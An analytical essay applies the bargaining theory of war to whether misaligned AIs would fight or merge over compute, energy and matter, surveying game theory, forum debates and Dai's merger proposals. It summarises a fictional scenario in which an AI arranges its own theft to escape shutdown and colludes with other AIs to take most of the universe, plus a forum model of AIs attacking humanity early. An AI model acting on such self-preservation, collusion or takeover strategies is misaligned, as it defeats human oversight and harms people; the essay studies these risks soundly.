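# Would misaligned AIs fight each other over resources? The bargaining theory of war applied to compute, energy and matter

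## Why rational parties should not fight, and what AIs would dispute

The bargaining model of war is a game theory model that political scientists use to study why wars happen. Two parties want the same resource. They can divide it by agreement, or they can fight, in which case one of them wins the whole resource but both suffer losses, because fighting uses up or destroys part of what they want. Even the loser would have done better to hand everything over at the start and avoid the losses. The puzzle is why parties ever fight when they could split the resource beforehand and keep what a war would destroy.

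Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out the puzzle of why rational states fight in the form that later writers have used. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to conflict between people and AI systems. The model can also be applied to conflict between AI systems. Suppose several powerful systems, none pursuing quite what its makers intended, all need the same chips, power stations and raw materials. Would they fight or come to terms?

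### Misaligned AIs and what they would want

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects several definitions. Some authors call goals misaligned when they are undesirable from a human point of view, while others apply the word to unintended behaviour caused by a fault in the system's objectives. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also includes the intentions of society at large. The choice of definition hardly matters for rivalry among AIs, because two systems can both be misaligned under any of these definitions and still have different goals from each other.

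A modern AI system picks up its goals in training rather than having developers write them in line by line, and it can learn goals they didn't intend. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. In one of Thorstad's examples, researchers who wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block's top, and the system learned to stand the red block on end and let it fall. Even with the right reward, a system can learn a goal that leads it astray in new settings. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Misalignment can also be slight. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned.

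We can say what an AI "wants" without claiming anything about its inner life. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the preferences of a population of AIs as a summary of what its members reliably do, which is all the bargaining model requires.

Systems with different goals, such as collecting keys and stacking blocks, can still have reason to seek the same things, because certain means are useful for many different ends. This is usually called instrumental convergence. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs processors to run its search, and it would play better with chess books and tutors, which cost money. It therefore has a reason to acquire more computing power and money, even though neither is part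 of its goal. If its goal gives no weight to the law, it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The same argument applies to a robot whose goal is to prove theorems.

Compute, energy and matter are the clearest cases. Compute (processing power and the chips that supply it) runs an AI and any copies it makes of itself. Energy runs the chips. Matter can become more chips, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) observe in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that it can also become space probes and defences. All of these help with almost any project. Timing sharpens the competition because, as Omohundro notes, an agent that acquires a resource early can use it for longer and keep others from using it. If others already hold the resource, the agent has a reason to get it from them by trade, trickery or force.

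Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize the argument in a model of a universe divided into regions. At each step an agent chooses an action in every region; some actions consume resources and some produce them. At the end the agent scores each region and adds up the scores. In this model, an agent can gain by taking resources even from a region it is indifferent to, meaning one whose score is the same whatever happens there. This is possible when some course of action in the region returns all the resources it uses and yields new ones as well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch" and give the example of solar panels, which generate more energy than was used to make them. If the agent has the starting resources to spare, it can add the cheap lunch to its plan without losing anything, and it gains if the extra resources make a better plan possible elsewhere. It will then pass them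 up only if its goals give it a particular reason to.

In the same paper's model, the agent will trade and cooperate only while that brings in more than taking the resources by force or other means. The model has only one agent, so this result does not predict war between AIs. Anyone else in the universe is treated as part of the environment in some region and makes no plans, threats or offers. The model therefore leaves out how much an agent would gain by using force against an opponent that reasons as well as it does.

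Philosophers dispute how much instrumental convergence can predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats an agent's final goals as if drawn at random and asks whether the agent would more likely than not pursue power, which includes resources. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that it would, but notes that without knowing an agent's goals, one often cannot rank its options by how much power they give. Prediction is easier for agents with a good chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad is more sceptical. Even if power would help an agent, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone that it will do so no matter what it must sacrifice. Most people would benefit from more money but do not rob banks, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law.

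Thorstad doubts that AIs would go so far as to disempower humanity, but rivalry between AIs requires much less. Two AIs are rivals over compute if each prefers more of it to less, there is not enough for both, and neither cares much how the other fares. An AI whose goal a few servers could satisfy would soon stop competing, but one with an open-ended goal would continue because, as Mohseni notes, more resources promote almost any such goal. Thorstad's doubt does bear on how much an AI would risk for a larger share, which the bargaining model represents through the costs of fighting.

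### The bargaining range

Call the parties A and B, and let the resource have size 1. An agreement gives A a share x and leaves 1 − x for B. If the parties fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, both greater than zero and both in the same units as the resource. Before the fight, then, A can expect

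p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a

and B can expect 1 − p − b. A prefers the agreement if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which comes to the same thing as x being less than p + b. Both prefer it when

p − a < x < p + b.

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both parties prefer to fighting. Its width is a + b, the combined cost of the war. Because both costs are above zero, some division is always better than war for both parties, whatever the value of p.

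Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute 100 units of compute. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. A can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both do better than fighting under any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units and B the rest.

| A's share | B's share | A's gain over fighting | B's gain over fighting |
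|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | −5 | +25 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | +20 |
| 60 | 40 | +10 | +10 |
| 70 | 30 | +20 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | +25 | −5 |

In every row the gains add up to 20 units, the total the parties would have lost by fighting. Each party's share of that saving depends on where in the range they settle, so their interests still conflict over the terms.

The costs of fighting include whatever the fight destroys and whatever the parties divert to attack and defence, but Fearon measures them against the value of winning. If two states have little to gain from beating each other, a and b are large even when neither expects much damage. The same is true of AIs. If A cares only half as much about the 100 units as before, but a fight would do it the same harm, its cost doubles to 20 on a scale where the whole stock is worth 100, and the bargaining range widens to between 40 and 70. An AI of the sort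 Thorstad has in mind, which has a use for resources but also cares about other things that a war would damage, has a high cost of fighting in this sense and will settle for less.

Unequal strength shifts the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting, but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range for A's share runs from 80 to 100. At 0.95 the formula gives 85 to 105, but the range stops at 100 because A cannot have more than everything. B would then rather give up the whole stock than fight, because B's expected result from a fight is below zero (5 − 10 = −5). The range narrows when each side loses less from the fighting itself. If that loss is one unit each and A's chance of winning is again 0.6, A's share has to fall between 59 and 61.

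The payoffs from fighting, 50 for A and 30 for B, are the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. A rational party rejects any deal that gives it less. Mohseni warns against confusing this point with how a party would do if the other did not exist. Suppose B was running 60 of the 100 units before A appeared. Every agreement in the range now leaves B with between 30 and 50, so B loses at least 10 units without a fight, yet it is still rational for B to accept. Mohseni makes the point about humans who face far more capable AI, but it holds for any two parties that can hurt each other.

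### The cost as a destroyed fraction

Some papers model the cost of war differently. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), fighting destroys a fraction d of the resource, the winner takes the remaining 1 − d, and the loser gets nothing. A then expects p(1 − d) from war and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d), so A's share can run from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), a range of width d. If war would destroy a fifth of the 100 units and p is still 0.6, A expects 48 and B expects 32, which puts A's share between 48 and 68. The range is still 20 units wide, but it is slightly lower than before because the party more likely to win is now also more likely to end up with the damaged resource.

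Goldstein also uses this version, but the preprint mistakenly gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what B expects from war. The most that B will let A have is 1 minus that amount, or 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Powell also adds a starting division of the resources. Let A begin with 20 of the 100 units and B with 80. A expects 48 from a war, so it prefers war to keeping this division, while B expects 32 and does not. (They could never both prefer war, since their expectations from it add up to only 80.) If B knows A's strength and can make a single offer, it will raise A's share to 48, just enough that A gains nothing by fighting, and keep 52 for itself. B gives up 28 units but still has 20 more than it would expect from a war, and those 20 are again what fighting would have destroyed. Under these conditions B always does better to make the concession than to fight, however large it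 has to be.

### What the result depends on

Each side has to act as a single party that bears the costs of the war and receives the gains. Fearon sets aside cases where a leader enjoys the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. An AI "party" might be one system, a group of identical copies or a coalition of different systems. Goldstein argues that the make-up of the players matters less than the structure of the game. That seems right as long as the copies or coalition members share gains and losses.

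The parties must also know that there is one true probability, p. In the example both knew it was 0.6, but Fearon's argument allows their estimates to differ. They can still be sure that a range exists, though perhaps not where it lies. The resource has to be divisible too, so that the parties can split it at 57 units as easily as at 50.

The range of possible agreements also depends on attitudes to risk. The formula assumes that a party values a sure 50 units as much as an even chance of 100 or nothing. A party that dislikes gambling prefers the sure thing, which widens the range, and Fearon notes that if both parties are like this, a range exists even when war costs nothing. If a party likes gambling, the range can disappear. Suppose A values a share x at x², so that 100 units are worth four times as much to it as 50, and fighting still costs A a tenth of what the whole stock is worth to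 it. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, so it will accept no less than about 71 units (0.71² is roughly 0.5). B, whose attitudes are unchanged, will concede at most 70. No agreement is better than war for both parties, even though neither has made a mistake. Fearon thinks few heads of state have had such a taste for risk, with Hitler a possible exception, because a leader who kept taking these gambles could expect to lose the state eventually. That argument applies to leaders who want to keep what they hold, and it is little evidence of what attitudes to risk training might give an AI.

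A bargaining range also requires that neither party enjoy the fight or the other's losses too much. The range exists because fighting leaves the parties worse off in total than a deal would, and enjoyment of the harm offsets that loss. In the 100-unit example, the range would vanish if A got satisfaction worth more than 20 units from fighting B, because that would exceed the two parties' combined losses from fighting.

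### Why wars happen anyway

Fearon argued that most earlier explanations of war did not address this puzzle. One explanation is anarchy, meaning that no world government exists to stop states from fighting. Misaligned AIs beyond the reach of any court would be in the same position, but the lack of an enforcer does not explain why anyone would fight when a less destructive way to settle the dispute is available. A second explanation is that a declining state attacks a rising one before it is too late. This does not explain why the rising state, which has every reason to avoid a war while it is weak, would not offer its rival enough concessions to prevent one. A third is that war occurs when both sides expect to gain more than they lose by fighting. In the 100-unit example, A expects to win 60 units and B expects to win 40, and each expects to lose 10 in the fighting, so both expect a net gain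 from war, but both would still do better with a deal.

To explain a fight, we need to know what keeps the parties from finding a division inside the range, or from sticking to it. Fearon considers three candidates. The first is that one party has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it to get a better deal. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both parties prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. The third is indivisibility, where sharing the good would destroy most of its value, which leaves few possible outcomes and perhaps none within the range. *Conflict*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, lists versions of all three as possible reasons for AI agents to fight instead of negotiating, with shifts in power standing for the commitment problem.

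Powell doubts that private information explains as much about war as political scientists have claimed. In models that rely on it, better knowledge brings peace, because a party that knows exactly what its rival would accept will always offer it. But in 1939 the British government became less willing to give Hitler what he wanted as it grew surer of what that was. Powell concludes that in such cases the problem is commitment. If he is right, AIs that knew each other's strength perfectly would have removed only one of the obstacles to a settlement.

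Fearon himself doubts that indivisible stakes explain war. States can usually add money to a deal or link one dispute to another, and where only two outcomes are possible they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. When states don't make such arrangements, Fearon suspects that domestic politics is usually the obstacle. Before the Franco-Prussian War, nobody seems to have proposed that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne reign in alternate years. A throne can be shared this way, but the arrangement would have broken too many conventions for anyone to accept it.

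## The view that misaligned AIs would settle

Writers who expect misaligned AIs to settle can accept Fearon's account of why rational states fight. They argue that advanced AIs could overcome the same obstacles to a settlement by means that states lack. Two AIs might be able to let each other inspect their minds, which states cannot do, and to replace themselves with a single successor that both have designed and checked, which states can rarely do.

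### Trade or merge

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade must pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but for as long as the merged company exists they must pay agency costs, the expense of getting managers and staff to pursue the owners' goals instead of their own.

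Dai thought AIs could escape these problems. Two AIs could build a third whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, then give it everything they own and know. Each would have to check the new AI only once, while it was being built. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If so, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves could all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had. That process might stop when two groups remained, because no third party would be left to check them.

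Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), partly to answer the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people should worry less about future robots' values than about sharing a law with them. Once robots are far more capable than people, Hanson wrote, people will be like retirees choosing a country to live in. They will have few skills to offer and will mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If the robots keep peace among themselves with the same law they use with people, people could live comfortably on what they own. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep peace among themselves, let alone the same law that protects people.

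Dai also thought that a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets humans shut it down or change how it works, probably could not merge with an AI that is not corrigible in the same way. Misaligned AIs might therefore find it easier to settle with one another than with an AI under human control.

In the discussion that followed, Hanson found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better than people at coordinating. He had earlier pointed out that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai answered that most real-world coordination costs seem to come from differences in values, and added an argument that does not depend on merging. Biological evolution has explored only a small region of possible mind designs. AI developers, or competition among AIs, will explore a much larger region, which is bound to contain minds that coordinate far better than people do. Coordination is a competitive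 advantage, so the search should favour those minds unless coordination has to be traded off against something else.

Dai's argument is about what a long search would eventually produce, so it is weaker for the first powerful misaligned AIs, which a few developers will have trained for other purposes. Adele Lopez gave a shorter argument in an answer to *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023): sufficiently intelligent AIs would see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and would be clever enough to overcome any obstacles to it. But intelligence also helps an AI deceive a rival, and it is hard to predict whether deception or detection would improve faster. One reader of Dai's 2019 post thought coordination might be harder for AIs than for people, because a program that can copy itself anywhere can break a deal and escape punishment more easily than a person with a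 body.

### Would rational agents ever go to war?

In 2017, commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, argued over whether two advanced agents could trust each other enough to avoid war. One claimed that any two sufficiently advanced agents would fight, but admitted that this was an overstatement. The commenter reasoned that an agent knows the goal of another agent it has built, but must rely on what a stranger tells it. The stranger could send its source code as proof, but it could also fake the code, and proof becomes harder as the agents become more advanced. Since each would always suspect the other of cheating, destroying the other would be safer. The commenter made an exception for two copies of the same program, though even copies might cheat.

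Another commenter disagreed, arguing that war wastes resources and so happens only when the two sides expect different outcomes, which means at least one holds a mistaken belief that harms it. On this view, sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely outcome of a war and divide the resources in that proportion. The commenter allowed that perhaps nobody can yet say how to arrange this when messages can be faked, but expected superintelligences to find a way because both stand to gain.

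A third commenter used Fearon's paper to challenge the optimist, who had dismissed commitment problems. The optimist might be right about superintelligences, though intelligence does not obviously enable an agent to make binding commitments. The commenter thought private information was harder to dismiss, since the prospect of war encourages secrecy and bluffing. A superintelligence also might not be the single actor that Fearon's argument assumes, because the part of it that decides on war might take most of the gains and leave the losses to the rest.

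The optimist suggested that two AIs about to go to war could agree on a substitute, such as a simulated war or a real one confined to 1% of the universe, and commit in advance to accepting the result. The commenter who had cited Fearon suspected that agents who know too little about each other to bargain might also know too little to agree on such a test. This commenter sketched a game to examine the question. One party privately learns its own cost of war, then either opens negotiations or makes a demand and fights if the other refuses. An added move at the start lets both parties agree to a procedure that would reveal the hidden cost. If no version of the game led to war, that would be good evidence for the optimist's view.

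The commenter who expected war then described how it might start. A benevolent AI suspects that its neighbour wants only to make paperclips, so it fortifies its power supply. This sets off an unstable arms race that could end in war. The optimist replied that the two would merge at once, on terms that reflected the threat. If the paperclip AI could destroy half of what the other valued, the merged AI would give paperclips more weight. The first commenter worried that this rewards an AI for becoming more dangerous. The optimist thought the AIs could take the possible arms race into account without actually having one. Similarly, they could deal with secret weapons by promising a larger share to a party whose hidden advantage passed an agreed check. One reply was that even mentioning a secret advantage gives some of it away.

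Much of the optimist's case depends on the word "sufficiently". When pressed, the optimist said that the standard was closer to a mathematical ideal than to human rationality, and that it included the ability to make binding commitments. That definition assumes away the commitment problem and leaves open whether real AIs would meet the standard. Two AIs can also disagree about who would win without either reasoning badly, for example if one knows about a weapon that the other has never heard of.

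### How a merger would work

LessWrong's *Values handshakes* explains mergers with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. An AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and one from the Andromeda galaxy wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If they fight, each risks destruction and both must spend resources on arms. The winner might be too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might wreck everything rather than surrender. If both can predict who would win, the fight is also pointless. They could instead merge in four steps.

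1. They estimate who would win. Suppose both accept that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance and the thumbtack AI 40%. Each may need proof of the other's strength.
2. They fix the proportions in which a successor will serve their goals. Alexander uses the chances of victory, 60 to 40, though the parties might prefer other proportions.
3. They build the successor together, and each inspects it during construction to make sure that it will serve both goals as agreed.
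4. They hand over all their resources to the successor, which replaces them.

In the earlier example of 100 units of compute, a 60 to 40 merger is worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, compared with the 50 and 30 they could expect from a war.

The third step assumes that an AI can state its goal clearly enough to build it into another system. But a modern system's goals may be spread through a neural network, with no formula to copy. In the discussion of the 2019 post, Dai suggested that AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and have the successor maximise a weighted average of the outputs. Dai expected AIs that could not do this to lose out to others that could.

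The handover makes the agreement binding because neither side keeps an army to attack the other with. In an example from the same discussion, A would beat B with probability 0.9, and a war would cost each side a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A winning on nine of the ten faces. But if A loses the roll and still has its army, it can attack anyway. That raises B's overall chance of defeat to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B has good reason to refuse the die.

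One party might still cheat by holding back its resources after the other has handed over its own. To prevent this, they can build the successor so that if only one party hands over its resources, the successor serves that party alone, and neither loses anything by going first.

Alexander also thinks a merger would be better than dividing the universe into two territories. Suppose 50 of the 100 units can each make two paperclips or one thumbtack, and the other 50 can each make one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI takes 60% of each kind and the AIs never trade, it makes 90 paperclips and the thumbtack AI makes 60 thumbtacks. A joint successor could use each kind for what it does best and make 100 of each product. The AIs could get the same result by trading, but then they would have to bargain and enforce their agreements, which Dai wanted to avoid. A merged AI would also deal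 with any third party as a single agent.

### The trap in a weighted average

A goal that gives 60% of the weight to A's aims does not necessarily give A 60% of the resources. Suppose A wants red paperclips, B wants blue ones, and each unit of resources makes one paperclip of either colour. They build a successor to maximise 0.6 × red + 0.4 × blue. Each red paperclip adds 0.6 to the successor's score and each blue one adds 0.4, so it makes only red paperclips.

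| Red | Blue | 0.6 × red + 0.4 × blue | 0.6 × ln(red) + 0.4 × ln(blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | −∞ |
| 80 | 20 | 56 | 3.83 |
| 60 | 40 | 52 | 3.93 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 3.91 |
| 40 | 60 | 48 | 3.85 |

B would refuse this merger because it would get nothing from it, whereas it could expect 30 units from a war. Adjusting the weights does not help. The successor makes only red or only blue, whichever has more weight, however small the difference. If the weights are exactly equal, every division scores the same, so the successor has no reason to choose one over another.

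The parties can avoid the trap by writing the shares into the contract, so that 60 units must go to red and 40 to blue. They can also hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of a successor devoted to red and B a 40% chance of one devoted to blue. Or they can give the successor a goal with diminishing returns, so that each extra paperclip of a colour counts for less than the one before. The last column of the table does this with natural logarithms. One more red paperclip adds about 0.6 divided by the number of red paperclips to the score, and one more blue adds about 0.4 divided by the number of blue. The score is highest when these two amounts are equal, at 60 red and 40 blue.

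Dai noticed the problem within two months of proposing mergers. In an example from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each counts the future as a success only if its product takes up at least 60% of the accessible universe. A successor that gave both goals equal weight would pursue whichever had the better chance of success, however small the difference, so the other AI would refuse to merge. Fixed shares fail too, because a 50/50 split gives neither AI anything it values. The AIs need a lottery, but the successor would have no reason to hold one, because under standard decision theory an agent never values a lottery above the better of its two prizes. The AIs therefore have to hold the lottery before they settle the successor's goal, and give up control of their resources before the lottery so that the loser can't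 back out.

Differences in belief can also prevent a merger. Dai imagines two AIs that find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 and is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. A try costs a dollar, which each could otherwise spend on something worth 2. If they stayed separate, each would try its own guess, because the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance. A try would then be worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the successor would leave the safe alone. Since both AIs can foresee this, they refuse to merge. Dai concluded that the usual definition of rationality suits individuals, and that AIs acting for groups may need a broader one.

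### A treaty in a fictional scenario

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a fictional scenario, set mostly in 2027, in which misaligned AIs make two such deals. Agent-4, a misaligned American AI, fears that its developers will shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1, a misaligned Chinese AI assigned to study the copy, decides to cooperate with it. They form something like a merged company, with many copies of both working throughout the Chinese developer's operations. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither ever can.

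Later, after Deep-1 has been upgraded to Deep-2, the pair negotiate with Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to its developers. They agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space and Agent-4 25%, while Elara-3 will hold the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The misaligned AIs had put their own chance of a takeover at only 10%, so they get far more than their strength alone would justify. In the bargaining model, if that is also their chance of winning a war, Elara-3 should give up 75% only if the harm its side would suffer from war equals at least 65% of the value it places on all of space. In the scenario, Elara-3 makes the concession because it is horrified by the deaths a war would cause and is reluctant to gamble.

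To enforce the deal, the three AIs design a new one, Consensus-1, which must run on most of the world's AI chips. Making chips that can run nothing else takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and carry out mass surveillance. The treaty could collapse at any time, but it holds until Consensus-1 takes over enforcement. The misaligned AIs eventually leave for space. People reach the stars too, but permanently lose three quarters of the universe. The Chinese leadership, which had trusted Deep-2, learns too late that the AIs have betrayed it.

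The scenario illustrates what a settlement might require, but it is not evidence that AIs would reach one, since the author chose the outcome. The author followed the branch in which the treaty holds largely because it was easier to model. In a comment published with the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project calls the course of events "a bit too optimistic" and suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed. Kokotajlo still takes the scenario seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

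### What peace among AIs would mean for people

The European powers fought one another constantly but still divided much of Africa and Asia between them, as one reader of Dai's 2019 post pointed out. AIs could likewise make peace at people's expense. A settlement guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, and gives nothing to anyone whose agreement the parties don't need.

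Mohseni works out when people would do at least as well as before AI existed, if the AI they bargain with does not care about them. The main condition is

dependence + cost > share needed.

Dependence is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation. Cost is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. The share needed is the fraction of resources that would leave people as well off as before. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, people then need 20% of the resources. If the AI would lose 15% of its output without human help and people could inflict damage worth another 10%, the total is 25%, which is more than 20%, so the condition holds. If automation and better defences reduce both figures to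 5%, they total only 10%, and no deal the AI would accept leaves people as well off as they were.

Even when the condition holds, people may do worse than before, because an AI with enough bargaining power can keep most of the gains for itself. Rivalry between AIs that want human help could raise the human share, but in Mohseni's model they will not give more for that help than it is worth to them, and its value falls to zero as they learn to do without it. An AI could also harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. People would be no worse off if the AI could get everything it wanted without affecting anything they have.

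Mohseni doubts that Hanson's shared law would protect people once they had lost this leverage. Someone would have to enforce the law, and if another AI did so, people would depend on its goodwill. A constraint inside the AI itself would be a form of alignment.

People might still do well if one of the AIs doing the bargaining cared about them, as Elara-3 does. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might win a tenth of the universe for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, think that developers are nowhere near able to do that, and that a thousand AIs with a thousand strange goals would be no safer than one.

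Mohseni also doubts that one well-aligned AI would be enough. If AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, an AI that gives some to people grows more slowly than rivals that give nothing. An enforced division like the one in the scenario would remove that disadvantage by fixing each AI's share. But people would benefit only if an AI that cared about them had won a share before the division became binding.

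## The view that misaligned AIs would still fight

The simplest argument that misaligned AIs would fight comes from a post on an online forum about AI risk. One AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, another wants to fill it with pencils, and only one can succeed. Its author infers that the two are mortal enemies, and that many such AIs would fight until only one goal was left. Two versions of the same program could also be enemies. If an update changes the goal from blue paperclips to red ones, the old version gains nothing when the new one wins.

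In the bargaining model, opposed goals give the AIs something to bargain over but are not enough to cause a war. If the parties in the 100-unit example were a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser, a 60 to 40 split would still leave each 10 units better off than fighting.

The argument therefore needs a further premise. One possibility is that each AI counts anything less than the whole universe as failure, but a lottery with the same odds of winning as a war would still be better for both. Another is that each AI wants the other to fail as an end in itself, but that is spite, which requires more than different goals.

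The post's author adds an advantage to striking first. Suppose two AIs both plan to overthrow humanity. If they wait and gain strength together, they are certain to succeed, and each then has an even chance of beating the other. The author illustrates the choice with made-up figures, which can be read as each AI's percentage chance of being the final winner (A's chance comes first):

| | B attacks now | B waits |
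|---|---|---|
| A attacks now | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

A does better by attacking, whatever B does. It gets 51 instead of 50 if B waits, and 20 instead of 10 if B attacks. The same is true for B, so both attack and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the textbook case of a commitment problem. The dilemma depends on the one percentage point an AI gains by attacking a rival that waits. If that attack gave it 49 instead of 51, neither AI would have a reason to attack as long as it expected the other to wait. The author doubts that a third party could keep the peace, because the only one strong enough would be another AI that wanted to destroy them both.

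Delay also brings new rivals. In the author's model, an AI's chance of final success is its chance of beating humanity divided by the number of equally strong contenders. An AI with a 1% chance today gains nothing by waiting until it is certain of beating humanity if there will be 100 contenders by then. An AI that grows slowly in a crowded field should therefore attack at once, however poor its odds. A peace treaty among the AIs would not by itself remove the pressure to attack early, since an equal share for each of 100 AIs is also 1%.

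### Six causes of conflict

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) make a more careful case in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton lists the ways rational agents could end up in a costly conflict. A rational agent chooses whatever has the best expected result, judged by its own goals and given its beliefs. A conflict is "costly" if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. This definition covers much more than war, and Clifton concedes that it doesn't separate minor waste from catastrophe.

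The full list has six entries. The examples here apply them to two AIs.

| Cause | Example | Possible in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that a party cannot or will not disclose | A gambles that B is weak, and B turns out to be strong | Yes |
| Commitment problem | A attacks now because B will soon be stronger and cannot bind itself to restraint | Yes |
| Indivisibility, with no way to hold a lottery | Both need the same facility and cannot draw lots for it | Yes |
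| A wasteful equilibrium when a better one exists | Each arms because it expects the other to arm, though both would rather disarm together | Yes |
| Miscoordination | A firmly demands 65 of 100 units and B firmly demands 45 | No |
| Fear of a rival that punishes cooperation | A refuses all deals because it suspects that B treats willing partners worse than stubborn ones | No |

The last column refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's plan is the best reply to the other's. In the first four rows, the parties can still fight even if they know each other's plans exactly, apart from any private information. In the last two rows, at least one party has misjudged what the other will do.

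The demands for 65 and 45 units are incompatible because they add up to 110 and only 100 are available. Either demand would have been acceptable alone, because B's leaves A with 55 units and A's leaves B with 35, in each case more than the party could expect from war. If A had learned of B's demand in time, it would have asked for 55. But a rational party has to act on its beliefs about a rival's plans, and reasonable beliefs can be false. Fearon left out this cause of war by assuming that the parties will find an efficient equilibrium wherever one exists. Clifton assumes only that each party does its best given its beliefs.

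### Is the list complete?

Clifton argues informally, by elimination, that the list is exhaustive, except perhaps for some implausible edge cases. The first case is one where neither party has private information. Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 that the parties can then reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone, provided they can make conditional commitments and hold a joint lottery. A conditional commitment is a binding rule that depends on what the other party has bound itself to do. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the parties must be unable to make such commitments or unable to hold the lottery. These two possibilities correspond to the rows on commitment and indivisibility.

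When the parties have both tools, private information can cause conflict only if they fail to disclose it. They might also settle into a worse equilibrium when an efficient one exists, though Clifton thinks this is unlikely. In the remaining cases, the parties are not in equilibrium. Either all of their plans allow an efficient outcome but they fail to reach it, or at least one party has adopted a plan that rules it out. Clifton finds only one reason an agent capable of conditional commitments would adopt such a plan, the fear in the last row, and considers it implausible.

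*The Causes of War*, a university lecture on human wars, gives four mechanisms that could lead rational actors to fight. Three are Fearon's, and the fourth is the cost of peace. Suppose A and B must guard any division of the 100 units, which uses up 12 units each over the years, while a war would use up 10 units each and end the need for guards. Peace then leaves 76 units to share and war leaves 80, so no division would make both better off than war. Clifton's list has no separate entry for this mechanism, but it fits under the commitment problem, since parties that could bind themselves not to attack would not need the guards.

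Clifton's list leaves out some causes of war because it treats each party as a single rational agent. *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) sets out five causes identified by the social scientist Chris Blattman, and three of them match the list. These are uncertainty, commitment problems and "intangible incentives" such as a desire for revenge. The last corresponds to what Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences, which shrink the range of deals that an agent prefers to fighting. Clifton's assumption rules out the other two, which are misperception and leaders who bear little of a war's harm. Real AIs can reason badly and coalitions of them can be divided, so they have more ways to end up at war than the list contains.

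Clifton lists indivisibility in a table of causes of costly conflict, but says in a footnote that rational agents who fight over an indivisible good are not behaving wastefully. The footnote is right if we judge before the fight and rule out lotteries. For instance, if B expects a payoff of 0.3 from war, B would not simply give the good to A. But the footnote conflicts with Clifton's definition of waste, which is based on the outcome after the fact. On that definition the war is always wasteful, because both parties would have been better off if the eventual winner had received the good without a fight.

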